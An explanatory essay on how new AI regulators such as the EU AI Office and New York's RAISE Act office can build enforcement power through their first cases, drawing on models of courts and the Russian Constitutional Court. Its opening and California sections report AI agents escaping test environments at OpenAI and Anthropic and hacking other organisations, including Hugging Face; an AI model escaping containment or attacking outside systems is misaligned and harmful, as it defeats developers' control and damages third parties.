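# How New AI Oversight Bodies Can Build Enforcement Power Through Their Early Decisions

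## Oversight bodies that can decide but cannot compel

Most courts, regulators and review boards depend on others to put their decisions into effect. In early December 2026 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, was about to find out how far this applies to it. During the summer, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped from test environments at the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. These would be the office's first formal cases, and its choice of first cases may affect how seriously companies take its later orders.

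Most of the evidence on how such a body wins obedience comes from courts, which rely on ministers, officials or police to carry out their judgments. Alexander Hamilton made this point in 1788 in Federalist No. 78, an essay urging Americans to adopt the proposed Constitution. He wrote that the judiciary has "no influence over either the sword or the purse" and needs the executive's help even to make its judgments effective. Hamilton meant to reassure readers that judges without control of soldiers or money could do little harm to anyone's liberty, and he thought their weakness was a reason to give them secure tenure.

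Plenty of courts have been as weak as he expected, but others have told presidents and parliaments to stop doing something and been obeyed. Nearly every country has courts, which publish their decisions and have fared very differently, so political scientists have been able to compare them in places as unlike as Argentina, Germany, Mexico and Russia. Epstein and Knight (2018) bring much of this work together in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*. They start from a question that the judges in their seminars keep asking, which is how a court can issue decisions that outsiders will respect and carry out while also building its standing over the years. A court that manages this has enforcement power, meaning the ability to get its decisions carried out, whatever its legal powers on paper.

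### What can happen to a decision

Compliance means doing what a decision requires in substance. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to give a prosecutor recordings of his conversations, and he did, though they ended his presidency within weeks. Evasion is formal obedience that leaves the forbidden conduct largely in place. After the same court held segregated schools unconstitutional in Brown v. Board of Education (1954), several southern states passed "pupil placement" laws, which let officials assign each child to a school on grounds such as aptitude or health. The laws did not mention race, but the schools stayed almost entirely segregated. Defiance is open refusal. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted National Guard soldiers at Central High School in Little Rock to keep nine Black students out, although a federal court had ordered integration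 to proceed.

Politicians can also respond with an override, which changes the law to cancel a decision, or with backlash, which is action against the body itself. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that Lilly Ledbetter, a factory supervisor, had sued too late over unequal pay, and in 2009 Congress rewrote the time limit. Hungary went much further and repealed every decision its Constitutional Court had issued before the new constitution of 2012. (Epstein and Knight also list this episode but place it in Poland, apparently by mistake.) In a case of backlash, Boris Yeltsin, angry that Russia's constitutional court could check him, suspended it in 1993, and the judges did not get back to work for nearly two years. Backlash usually takes milder forms. Epstein and Knight include impeaching judges, cutting the court's budget, changing the number of seats, removing whole subjects from its reach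 and requiring a supermajority before it can strike down a law. Backlash also happens in settled democracies. Epstein and Knight note that voters in the American states unseat judges at a higher rate than they unseat members of Congress.

For an AI regulator, evasion is probably the most likely of these. A developer ordered to assess a risk before each release could file a longer document without changing its tests, and few people outside the company could tell.

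The number of decisions that people obeyed is a poor measure of enforcement power, because judges who correctly foresee what a government will tolerate, and rule within those limits, should never meet defiance. One family of theories holds that judges always do this, which implies that attacks on courts should be very rare. Epstein and Knight reply that attacks happen regularly, because judges misread the politicians or decide that the ruling is worth the reprisal. Still, a perfect compliance record can come from strength or from timidity, so judging a body's power requires looking at what it asked for.

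### Who oversees AI in late 2026

The AI Office comes closest to an ordinary regulator. It supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described these powers just before they took effect; the 36 people are the staff of the office's evaluation unit. The office depends on the providers for information and on the EU budget for money. For enforcement, it relies on the Commission, which it is part of, on the EU's judges, and on companies wanting to keep selling in Europe.

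In the United States the states have taken the lead, partly through officials who already had broad powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An attorney general depends on subpoenas and the company's answers for information, on the state budget for money, and on a judge for anything binding. The court order would hurt the defendants more than the civil penalties, which are small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per proven violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 proven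 violations to cost a defendant a million dollars.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It depends on large developers for funding and for information, through their filings and incident reports, and largely on the state's attorney general for enforcement.

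Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department charges large developers proportional shares of the cost of running the scheme, and a developer that does not pay still owes the money and may face penalties. This funding is much safer than a gift, and perhaps safer than a yearly appropriation from legislators. The sanctions are weaker. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a full year. If a developer fails to report a safety incident, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) caps at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney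 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Government institutes test AI models but cannot order developers to do anything. The best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, depends on developers for access to their models and on the British government for funding. It relies on ministers or the developers' goodwill for any action on what it finds.

Finally, some companies invite outside scrutiny. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and AI developers give evaluators such as the nonprofit METR access to their models. The company decides how much these outsiders see and whether to act on their conclusions. Meta also funds the Oversight Board through a trust.

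### Why a regulator that can fine still resembles a weak court

The AI Office resembles a court because it needs help from people it does not control to get from a suspicion to a paid fine. The resemblance is harder to see than it is for a testing institute, because a fine of 3% of a large company's turnover looks a lot like force.

The EU AI Office depends on evidence that the companies hold. After the summer's incidents, it first had only the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose. It judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relays Euronews reporting. Refusal alone can bring a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). That threat addresses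 refusals to answer, but it does much less about incomplete answers whose gaps the office cannot detect.

In the California case, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while it had told the public about 27. If this is right, legal demands extract more information than voluntary disclosure does, which is encouraging for the AI Office. But the higher number is still the company's own count. The AI Office has tried to rely less on companies' own accounts through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on the models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the AI Office's approach very cooperative before its powers took effect.

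Judges can then undo what the office achieves. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, and the Commission has lost very large competition cases this way. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022 and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. The cases now in preparation are vulnerable because the AI Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October, and Stanciuc writes that legal experts shared it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That may well be right, but if the judges disagreed, the office would lose the fine and be bound by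 the narrower reading of the Act in every later case.

Politicians can change the law at any time, even before a regulator has done anything they object to. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, which suggests the groups did not think that backing was secure.

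A company can also leave the market or withhold its newest product. In July 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models (models that handle images as well as text) from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, but a company that threatens to withdraw is offering to do the same thing itself, and European firms that rely on the model lose out either way. The threat to withdraw has limits, because Europe is a large market that a competitor would gladly take.

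A regulator has two advantages over a constitutional court. First, the loser in a constitutional court is often the government, which may have the votes to rewrite the law or replace the judges. A company that loses to the AI Office has to persuade someone else to take such steps. Second, the office can open a case on its own initiative, while a court must wait for someone to bring one.

So the office and its counterparts in the American states can choose which cases to take first (case selection) and when to hold back. An early case against a famous company over a frightening incident will get attention, but it may also be the one judges are most likely to throw out. Restraint, which means declining, postponing or narrowing a decision that the body has the power to make, can keep a young institution out of a fight it would lose. But the conduct it leaves alone continues in the meantime,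 and with AI agents that could do serious harm. Epstein and Knight recommend several forms of restraint to judges, along with anticipating what politicians will do and building public support, but they do not try to work out when one method works better than another.

Finally, an oversight body can choose whose support to seek. If it cannot enforce its own decisions, it needs voters, other governments, courts or customers to press for compliance. The AI Office has one possible ally it did nothing to recruit, California's attorney general, who is pursuing OpenAI over the same attack on Hugging Face.

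## Why governments and companies obey a body without force

A company usually obeys a regulator because it expects the state to force it to. If a developer refused to pay a fine under the AI Act, national authorities in the EU could try to seize its assets there. Explaining why companies obey therefore requires explaining why governments support the regulator. Ministers and legislators can cut a regulator's funding or rewrite its law, and it is not obvious why they would back a body whose decisions they sometimes dislike.

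Staton and Moore (2011), in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, argue that national courts, like international ones, cannot force governments to obey. A state can make one citizen pay a debt to another, but no higher authority can make the state keep its own promises. Formal models offer two explanations for why governments comply anyway. They may tolerate unwelcome rulings because attacking the court would hurt them more, or they may obey because they wanted a common rule and need a court to identify violations.

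### The range of rulings that politicians will accept

Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight (2001), in *The Role of Constitutional Courts*, built their model with new courts in mind, above all Russia's. The players are the court, a president and the two chambers of a parliament. The court moves first, deciding whether to take a case and, if it does, how to rule. The politicians then either accept the ruling or attack, by overriding, evading or ignoring it or by harming the court itself.

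Possible outcomes can be placed along a line. On federalism, for example, the line runs from the regions controlling nearly everything to the capital doing so. Each player has a preferred point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point. Politicians don't attack every ruling that misses their preferred point, because an attack can hurt them too. One German deputy told the political scientist Georg Vanberg that in a public fight with the constitutional court "one could easily get a bloody nose". Each politician therefore has a tolerance interval, a range of outcomes around the preferred point that they will accept, even if they dislike them. Outside that range, an attack is worth the risk.

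The length of the interval depends on four things. It shrinks when the case matters a great deal to the politicians (its salience), because they gain more from winning. It grows when the judges have produced clear, agreed rulings in that area of law, which Epstein and colleagues gauge by counting dissents. It also grows when the ruling is close to what the public wants, and when the court has diffuse support, meaning public confidence in the institution itself.

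A new AI regulator starts with little to make others obey it. It has no past rulings, and few voters have heard of it. A frightening incident makes its first cases matter more to the government, which then tolerates a narrower range of rulings just when the regulator has to act. Public opinion could help if voters want stricter rules for AI agents than ministers do.

Under the model, judges considering a single case should take it only if the intervals of all the politicians overlap, and then choose the outcome in the overlap that is closest to their own preferred point. If that point lies in the overlap, they can rule as though nobody constrained them. If there is no overlap, they should leave the issue alone, because any ruling may provoke someone.

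The intervals change over many cases. Politicians obey rulings that fall inside the overlap, and a run of such rulings builds public confidence in the court. Attacking the court then does politicians more harm, so every interval gets longer. Defied rulings have the opposite effect. Grundmanns (2021), who also models conflicts between courts and governments, describes how defiance reveals a court's weakness and may reduce its public support. Judges have more reason than politicians to care about this, because in the model the court stays for many rounds while each set of politicians plays only one.

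Epstein and colleagues claim that a court builds public confidence through a long record of being obeyed. They accept other researchers' finding that confidence does not rise or fall with any single ruling, so this part of their argument does not depend on judges pleasing the public. The link between obedience and confidence is plausible, but their own case gives it little support. Trust in Russia's court was low in 1993, and surveys later in the decade found little change, although its rulings were by then meeting less resistance.

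The model also implies, as Epstein and colleagues point out, that a new democracy most needs a court to settle its basic disputes in its early years, when the court is least able to do so. At first the court can mostly reinforce what the other branches already agree on. If the same is true of AI regulators, a cautious regulator would leave until last the risks that governments and companies disagree about most.

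### A worked example

Suppose a government can cut a new AI regulator's budget, and a large developer can refuse the regulator's orders and threaten to leave the market. The model was designed for branches of government, so including a company stretches it, but the logic still applies. All the numbers below are illustrative.

One issue is how much developers must report about safety incidents, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything, at once and in public). The company prefers 30 and will accept anything from 5 to 55. The government prefers 60 and will accept anything from 40 to 80. Both will therefore accept a ruling between 40 and 55. The regulator would like 65, so its best choice is a ruling at 54, just inside that range.

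The other issue is how often developers need a permit before releasing a model, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (for every model). The company prefers 10 and accepts anything up to 25, while the government prefers 70 and accepts anything from 50 to 90. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them will attack wherever the regulator rules.

Suppose each obeyed ruling adds 5 points to both ends of every interval and each defied ruling subtracts 5. Epstein and colleagues predict the direction of these changes but not their size, so the 5 is arbitrary.

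| Issue and history | Company accepts | Government accepts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, at the start | 5 to 55 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 55 |
| Incident reports, after three obeyed rulings | 0 to 70 | 25 to 95 | 25 to 70 |
| Incident reports, after three defied rulings | 20 to 40 | 55 to 65 | none |
| Release permits, at the start | 0 to 25 | 50 to 90 | none |
| Release permits, after three obeyed rulings | 0 to 40 | 35 to 100 | 35 to 40 |
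| Release permits, after three defied rulings | only 10 | 65 to 75 | none |

A regulator that starts with incident reports and is obeyed three times can then rule at 65, its preferred position. It can also issue a modest ruling on permits, which would have had no chance of being obeyed at the start. A regulator that starts with permits, rules at 60 and is defied three times ends up unable to rule safely on either issue. It can no longer do so on incident reports after only two defied rulings, because the intervals on both issues depend partly on the same public confidence.

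The model shows how judges can keep their authority, but it does not measure the harm from leaving releases alone for those three rulings. It therefore cannot show when a ruling is worth losing some of that authority.

### Obeying because everyone wanted the rule

The tolerance-interval model assumes that the public can come to value a court. The political scientist Clifford Carrubba built two models to try to explain where that value comes from, one of international courts (2005) and one of how courts develop (2009). *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel, 2013) extends the 2005 model, with trade as its main example.

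Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each of two countries gains 10 when the other cuts its tariffs and loses 4, in votes and industry support, when it cuts its own. If both cut, each gains 6. If only one cuts, it loses 4 and the other gains 10. If neither cuts, both get nothing. Each government does better by keeping its own tariffs, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cuts to none. Because they deal with each other year after year, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and that threat can sustain an agreement.

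This is harder in practice for two reasons. Cheating can be difficult to see, because a government can replace a tariff on wine with a health standard that keeps out just as much wine. The cost of complying also changes. Before a close election, a government might lose 15 by exposing an important industry to imports, and even the other members may then be better off overall if it breaks the rule for a while. But only that government knows its true cost, so any government that cheats can claim an emergency.

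In Carrubba and Gabel's test, the members as a group want a government to comply when the other governments' total gains from its compliance exceed all the losses, including that government's own. If three others would gain 10 each and one would lose 5, the group wants compliance as long as the government itself would lose less than 25.

Without a court, the members could punish every breach, but they would then also punish governments facing genuine emergencies and could end up in a trade war. A court lets them wait and find out more. In the model, a government breaks the rule when complying would be very burdensome, and someone harmed by the breach sues if litigation costs are low enough. Other governments file briefs for one side or the other. The defendant then decides how hard to fight, both in court and in private talks with the other governments. Fighting hard is so demanding that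 it is worthwhile only for a defendant whose burden really is heavy, so the effort gives the other governments evidence of that burden that a plea alone would not.

The judges see the briefs but not the private talks. They rule against the defendant if they think it is likely enough to obey, and they keep the penalty below what defiance would cost. The other members punish the defendant only if it loses the case, refuses to obey and has not fought hard enough to convince them that its costs were too high. As punishment, the defendant has to keep the rules for a set number of rounds while the other members do not, and then they forgive it.

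The court works as a fire alarm, alerting member governments to possible breaches, and as an information clearinghouse, where they learn who is hurt and how badly. The alarm is most useful when firms and individuals can sue, because governments then don't have to look for breaches themselves. Governments in the model obey the court even though nobody respects it or feels bound by its rulings. The court can also build support by doing this work. As Staton and Moore summarise Carrubba's 2009 model, judges challenge governments only when obedience would benefit the public on balance, and people gradually come to prefer a court that their leaders cannot ignore at will.

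The same logic limits the court's power. The court in the model wants to apply the rules more widely than the governments do, but it can't, because they will punish defiance only where they want compliance. Carrubba and Gabel conclude that the court can help governments reach the goals they set themselves but cannot push its own agenda any further. Some defiance is harmless in this model. When complying would be too great a burden, the other governments let the loser ignore the ruling so that the agreement survives. In the tolerance-interval model, by contrast, every defied ruling does some damage.

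Carrubba and Gabel themselves qualify this limit. Obeying rulings can change a country's economy and politics, so its government may come to want rules it once resisted. A court may also find a form of cooperation that nobody had thought of. Some scholars think the EU's Court of Justice did this with mutual recognition, the principle that a product lawfully on sale in one member state may generally be sold in the others.

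The model shows that this kind of obedience can last, but not that it will. Games with no fixed end have infinitely many solutions, and Carrubba and Gabel chose one that governments designing such an agreement would plausibly pick. They also assume that the governments have agreed in advance on when to punish.

The AI Act partly fits this model. AI developers are plausibly in a similar position to the trading countries, since each would like its rivals to test carefully while it saves the time itself. The AI Office's complaint tool and its channel for firms that build on the models are fire alarms, because they let people with something at stake report a breach. But developers cannot lawfully answer a rival's unsafe release with one of their own, so punishment has to come from the Commission, backed by the governments. The office's power is therefore limited by what those governments will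 support. If they never wanted the Act to cover what companies do in their own test environments, then under the model they will give the office little backing in a case about the summer's escaped agents, even if the legal argument is good.

### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

One way to check these ideas is to count how often governments obey court rulings against them. Between 1959 and 2000, the EU's Court of Justice heard nearly a thousand cases with member governments as defendants, and the governments lost about 80% of them. Some scholars say that governments mostly obey such rulings and that the exceptions are usually mistakes, so a lack of force does courts little harm.

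Carrubba and Gabel answer with a numerical example. Imagine that a government has 100 occasions to follow a rule and breaks it on 90 of them. It would obey a ruling against it in only 5 of those 90 cases. People who might sue can often tell when the government would ignore a ruling, so they drop 80 of the other 85 cases. Ten cases reach the court, and the government would obey a ruling against it in half of them. The judges foresee 4 of the 5 refusals and rule for the government in those cases. That leaves six rulings against the government, and it obeys five of them.

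The government lost most of its cases and obeyed five of the six rulings against it, a compliance rate of 83%, but the court ended only 5 of the 90 violations, less than 6%. A government that broke the rule only 6 times in 100, was sued and lost each time, and obeyed five of the rulings would have the same compliance rate. The published rate therefore cannot distinguish a country where the rule hardly matters from one where the government nearly always follows it.

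This is selection bias, because the cases that reach a ruling are not a representative sample of the violations. Carrubba and Gabel give the example of Alstom, an engineering company that employed about 30,000 people in France. In 2003 France rescued the company without consulting the European Commission, which EU law required it to do. The Commission declared the plan illegal, but in May 2004, as the first round of support was ending, it approved a version of the rescue. It never took France to court, so no defiance was recorded. Carrubba and Gabel suggest, as one plausible explanation, that the Commission feared France would ignore a judgment.

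Negotiation before a case makes it even harder to tell whether governments and companies are complying. Fjelstul and Carrubba, in *The Politics of International Oversight*, note that when an EU dispute ends in talks before trial, it can be very difficult to tell whether the government has started complying or the other side has dropped the challenge. Much regulatory work ends in such talks. If the AI Office reported in 2027 that companies had resolved most of its concerns voluntarily, that could mean either that the companies had started complying or that the office had dropped its concerns.

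Even a complete count of compliance would not be enough to show that a court has power of its own, because governments that feel bound by the court behave just like governments that happen to want the rule enforced. Staton and Moore agree that inferring power from compliance is a fallacy, but they warn against ignoring compliance, because a court can make independent decisions that nobody carries out. When they wrote in 2011, nobody had comparable figures for national and international courts.

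A report of high compliance with a regulator's decisions therefore needs to be checked against how many breaches there probably were, how many led to a case, how many cases ended in talks rather than a decision, and how much the orders demanded. For AI developers, the number of breaches is the hardest of these to find. If California's allegations about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents are right, a compliance rate based on only the public incidents would have missed most of the problem. Evasion also inflates the rate, because a ruling that a company obeys only on paper still counts as a success.

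### What the models leave out

Epstein and colleagues assume that every player knows everyone's preferred point and interval. They say they could relax this assumption without losing the main idea, and that doing so would help explain how judges and politicians learn about each other. Measuring the intervals is a bigger problem. For Russia they relied on speeches, press reports and expert judgments, and they concede that they cannot say how uncertain each placement is. They also treated the open conflict between the president and parliament as evidence that intervals were short. This is uncomfortably close to circular, because short intervals are supposed to predict that kind of trouble, although they did check their placements against votes in parliament.

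Companies gain by exaggerating how much a rule would hurt them, which is a worse problem for a regulator than simply not knowing. A developer that would grudgingly accept a rule may announce that the rule will drive it out of Europe. Carrubba and Gabel's model handles this better, because each government's costs are private and only an expensive defence reveals them. But a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for a large legal team to fight a rule that would barely hurt it, so the size of its legal effort is weak evidence of its costs.

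Both models also treat each institution as one person with one set of wishes. But government ministries disagree with each other, and a developer's safety staff may privately welcome an order that its sales team hates. This simplification probably overstates the danger to courts. Staton and Moore describe research suggesting that judges are freer where power is divided, because politicians who disagree find it hard to organise a response. Rewriting the AI Act to rescue one company would take broad agreement among the EU's 27 governments and its parliament. But the office that decides on cases sits inside the Commission, where fewer people would have to agree to drop a case quietly.

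The largest omission in these models is duty, since nobody in them obeys a ruling because it is the law. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing Comparative Insights* (Versteeg, 2026) gives several reasons why societies protect courts. Self-interest could explain two of them. Competing parties may want protection for when they are out of power, and people may believe that the rule of law is good for the economy. But Versteeg also describes a public that respects courts and expects officials to obey rulings they dislike. The tolerance-interval model includes this only as a threat from voters and leaves out any belief officials might themselves hold that they should obey.

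There are hints of such conviction. In 1998, five years after suspending Russia's constitutional court, Boris Yeltsin said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked because the court had decided and "there's nothing more one can do". He may have felt a duty to obey, or he may have calculated that attacking the court would now do him too much harm. Another story is harder to explain as calculation. Russian judges once asked American judges how they made sure that people carried out their decisions, and the Americans did not understand the question. The Russians reported that "it simply had not entered their heads" that people might not.

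Carrubba and Gabel leave a sense of duty out of their model to show that obedience can arise without it. If officials do feel some duty to obey, real courts should get more compliance than the model implies. The AI Office may get similar help from being part of the European Commission. The Office is new, but the Commission has been fining large companies for decades, and their lawyers are used to answering its letters. Government testing institutes, which give no orders, cannot draw on such a habit.

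## Choosing the first cases

A new body that cannot rely on a habit of obedience has to build one, mainly through its first cases. Russia had two constitutional courts in the 1990s, which shared many of the same judges and faced the same president, Boris Yeltsin. He suspended the first and tolerated the second. Epstein and colleagues used the two courts to test their tolerance-interval model, which advises a weak court to stay out of disputes where any ruling would provoke somebody powerful.

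### Russia's first constitutional court

The 1991 law creating Russia's Constitutional Court gave it wide powers. Judges could serve until the age of 65, hear complaints from ordinary citizens, advise on impeaching the president and take up some cases on their own initiative. One judge later said that the drafters had given the court every power held by any existing court.

The court's first ruling went well. In early 1992 the judges struck down Yeltsin's decree merging the police and the internal security service into one ministry, because only parliament could create ministries. Yeltsin was puzzled that a court could bind him, and he obeyed only after its chair, Valery Zorkin, coaxed him. Newspapers of every political leaning approved, since the ruling suggested that the judges were independent of him.

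In March 1992 Tatarstan, a republic within Russia, was about to hold a referendum on whether it was a sovereign state. The judges ruled that the question was unconstitutional, and Tatarstan's government ignored them. Zorkin asked parliament for help, and it passed a resolution backing the ruling and calling on Yeltsin to enforce it. Tatarstan held the vote about a week later anyway, and a majority voted yes. Politicians settled the matter in 1994 with a treaty between Moscow and Tatarstan.

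The judges then spent much of 1992 on Yeltsin's decrees banning the Communist Party. They sat for 52 sessions, heard 62 witnesses and fined the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev for refusing to testify. In November they upheld the ban on the party's national bodies but not on its local branches. Both sides could claim victory, and many observers admired the compromise. But it caused bitterness inside the court, partly because Zorkin had criticised the decrees in an interview before the case began. Several judges urged their colleagues to avoid politics and give priority to civil rights.

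Zorkin instead regularly took parliament's side against Yeltsin in public during 1993, and Yeltsin's administration took away Zorkin's car and the court's guards. On 21 September Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and told the court not to meet. Zorkin called the judges together that same day, and after three hours a majority held that the decree was grounds for removing the president. Yeltsin won the armed confrontation that followed. On 5 October the court announced that it would hear only petitions from citizens and organisations, roughly what the dissatisfied judges had wanted a year earlier. The next day Zorkin resigned as chair after Yeltsin's chief of staff threatened him with criminal charges. Yeltsin suspended the court on 7 October.

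### The second court and its docket

The constitution of December 1993 kept a constitutional court, and a law of July 1994 redesigned it. The number of judges rose from 15 to 19, and new judges received 12-year terms. The court lost the power to open cases itself, to judge whether political parties were constitutional and to give advice on impeachment. Citizens, on the other hand, found it easier to complain. The judges began work again in March 1995 and chose a very different mix of cases. Epstein and colleagues sorted the decisions of both courts into three areas:

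| Area | Decisions, 1992–93 | Of these, with a dissent | Decisions, 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of powers (president against parliament) | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Federalism (Moscow against the regions) | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Individual rights | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 34 |

The researchers estimate that the president and parliament disagreed so sharply about the first two areas in 1992–93 that no ruling could have satisfied both. The first court made 18 of its 29 decisions in those two areas, with little to protect it. In a January 1993 survey, 10% of Russians said they generally trusted the court, compared with 23% for Yeltsin.

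The later judges deliberately avoided such fights. In December 1995, just before parliamentary elections, they refused to hear a petition from deputies challenging the rule that a party needed 5% of the vote to win seats from its list. One judge explained that the court had to "find a stable niche in the state machinery". When they heard a challenge to the decrees that had started the war in Chechnya, they left some issues undecided and mostly found for Yeltsin. In 1998 they ruled that he could not run for president again, but he had already said he didn't plan to. That same year, he said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked.

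### How much the Russian comparison proves

The second court might have survived no matter which cases it chose. The new constitution had settled most of the quarrel over presidential power in Yeltsin's favour, so he had less to fear from judges. The judges he added in the reform also moved the court closer to his views.

The judges were only partly responsible for the change in the docket. Epstein and colleagues classify federalism cases as dangerous in the first period and safe in the second, because the new constitution had fixed the main principles of federalism and Yeltsin was winning over regional leaders with treaties. By this classification, the safe share of the docket rose from 38% to 88%. If only individual-rights cases count as safe in both periods, it rose to 71%. About a third of the increase therefore came from politicians settling the federalism issue. The 1994 law probably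 explains some of the rest, since it made citizens' complaints easier and stopped judges from opening political cases themselves.

Epstein and colleagues reply that the judges had plenty of cases to choose from. The first court received about 30,000 petitions and the second about 40,000, so they argue that neither could have been short of rights cases. This is a fair point, but the totals do not show how many serious petitions of each kind arrived, and the researchers accept that a full test would need those figures. They also decided themselves which issues were safe, when they already knew which court had survived.

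Two details fit the theory badly. The ruling on the merged ministries was a separation-of-powers case, the most dangerous kind, and Yeltsin obeyed it. Zorkin's public campaigning may have harmed the court as much as its choice of cases did. The second court's chair also spoke publicly about the Chechnya case before the ruling, but he signalled support for the president.

It is also hard to see how a court could have kept quiet in September 1993, when Yeltsin dissolved parliament without the power to do so. That is close to the worst breach a constitutional court can face. Under the model, the court should have declined the case. Declining might have saved the court, but Yeltsin would then have broken the constitution without any judge objecting.

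Russia's Constitutional Court survived but did not become powerful. Zorkin became chair again in 2003. Since 2009 the president has nominated the chair, whom the judges used to elect. In March 2020 the judges approved constitutional amendments that let Vladimir Putin run for two more terms, cut the court to 11 judges and let the president ask the upper house of parliament to dismiss them. In October 2022 they upheld the treaties annexing four regions of Ukraine.

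Ginsburg's *Courts and New Democracies* quotes the political scientist Alexei Trochev, who argues that rulers, authoritarian or democratic, tolerate a constitutional court only if it brings them important benefits and does not "interfere too much with public policies". Such a court may never see a ruling defied. In Russia the president grew stronger faster than the court did, so the judges never got to use whatever public confidence their safe cases had won them. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it waits for companies to become easier to confront while they grow richer and more important to governments.

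### Claiming a large power in a small case

Some judges have used low-profile cases to claim powers that politicians would have contested in prominent ones. *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Tommasini, 2024) studies how courts in Colombia, India and Malaysia came to review constitutional amendments. None of the three constitutions expressly gave courts this power, and politicians had good reason to resist it, because they amend the constitution to override constitutional rulings against them.

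A government has little to gain from attacking a court over a low-stakes case, because the ruling has almost no immediate effect on it. The precedent may constrain it a great deal later, but busy ministers may not notice. Tommasini contrasts an amendment that admits foreigners to public universities with one on abortion. A court could claim the power to review amendments in either case, but the whole political class would be watching only the abortion case.

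Malaysia is Tommasini's only example of this method. In 1977, its highest court refused to review constitutional amendments. In 1988, after a feud in the governing party had drawn in the judges, the government removed the head of the judiciary and passed an amendment that deleted the words "judicial power" from the constitution's article on the courts. The judges were then cautious for about two decades. In 2010, while dismissing a case, they remarked that even an amendment could be invalid if it violated the constitution's basic structure.

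The judges went further in 2017, in a dispute over compensation for land the state had taken. They had to decide whether a law restricting the High Court's role in setting the amount was constitutional. They said the 1988 amendment violated the separation of powers, though their wording was ambiguous and they did not strike the amendment down. Less than a year later they heard the case of Indira Gandhi, a Malaysian Hindu whose husband had converted to Islam and then converted their children without her consent. Few subjects are more sensitive in Malaysia than religious conversion. The judges ruled for her and declared that parliament could not abolish judicial review even by amending the constitution, and by then they could cite the land case as precedent.

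Tommasini infers from the result that the judges planned the sequence of cases, but they may have taken the cases as they came. Weak opponents may also explain part of their success. The coalition that had governed since independence was losing strength, and it lost office in May 2018, a few months after the second ruling. Courts can also build this power in high-stakes cases. India's judges did so in fights over land reform that the government cared about intensely, and they kept the power despite repeated overrides and an attack on the court's membership. Tommasini credits the Indian judges' success mainly to timing and to rulings that let the government win the case at hand.

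The EU AI Office's claim that the AI Act covers some of what developers do in their test environments is contested. The office could try to get EU judges to accept it first in a minor case, perhaps over missing documents at a smaller company, before relying on it against OpenAI. But its opponents would notice, because a handful of large developers employ lawyers to watch for such precedents. EU courts also let parties with an interest in the result join a case.

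### Cases where the law and the public agree

The American legal scholar Alexander Bickel argued in 1962 that judges protect their authority by avoiding certain cases, a skill he called the "passive virtues". He had in mind cases like Naim v. Naim, in which a Chinese man challenged Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. The case reached the US Supreme Court in 1955, soon after the Court had condemned segregated schools. The ban was probably unconstitutional, but more than half the states had one and polls found that over 90% of white Americans opposed such marriages. The justices avoided the case because striking down the ban would have enraged the public and upholding it would have undercut their own precedent.

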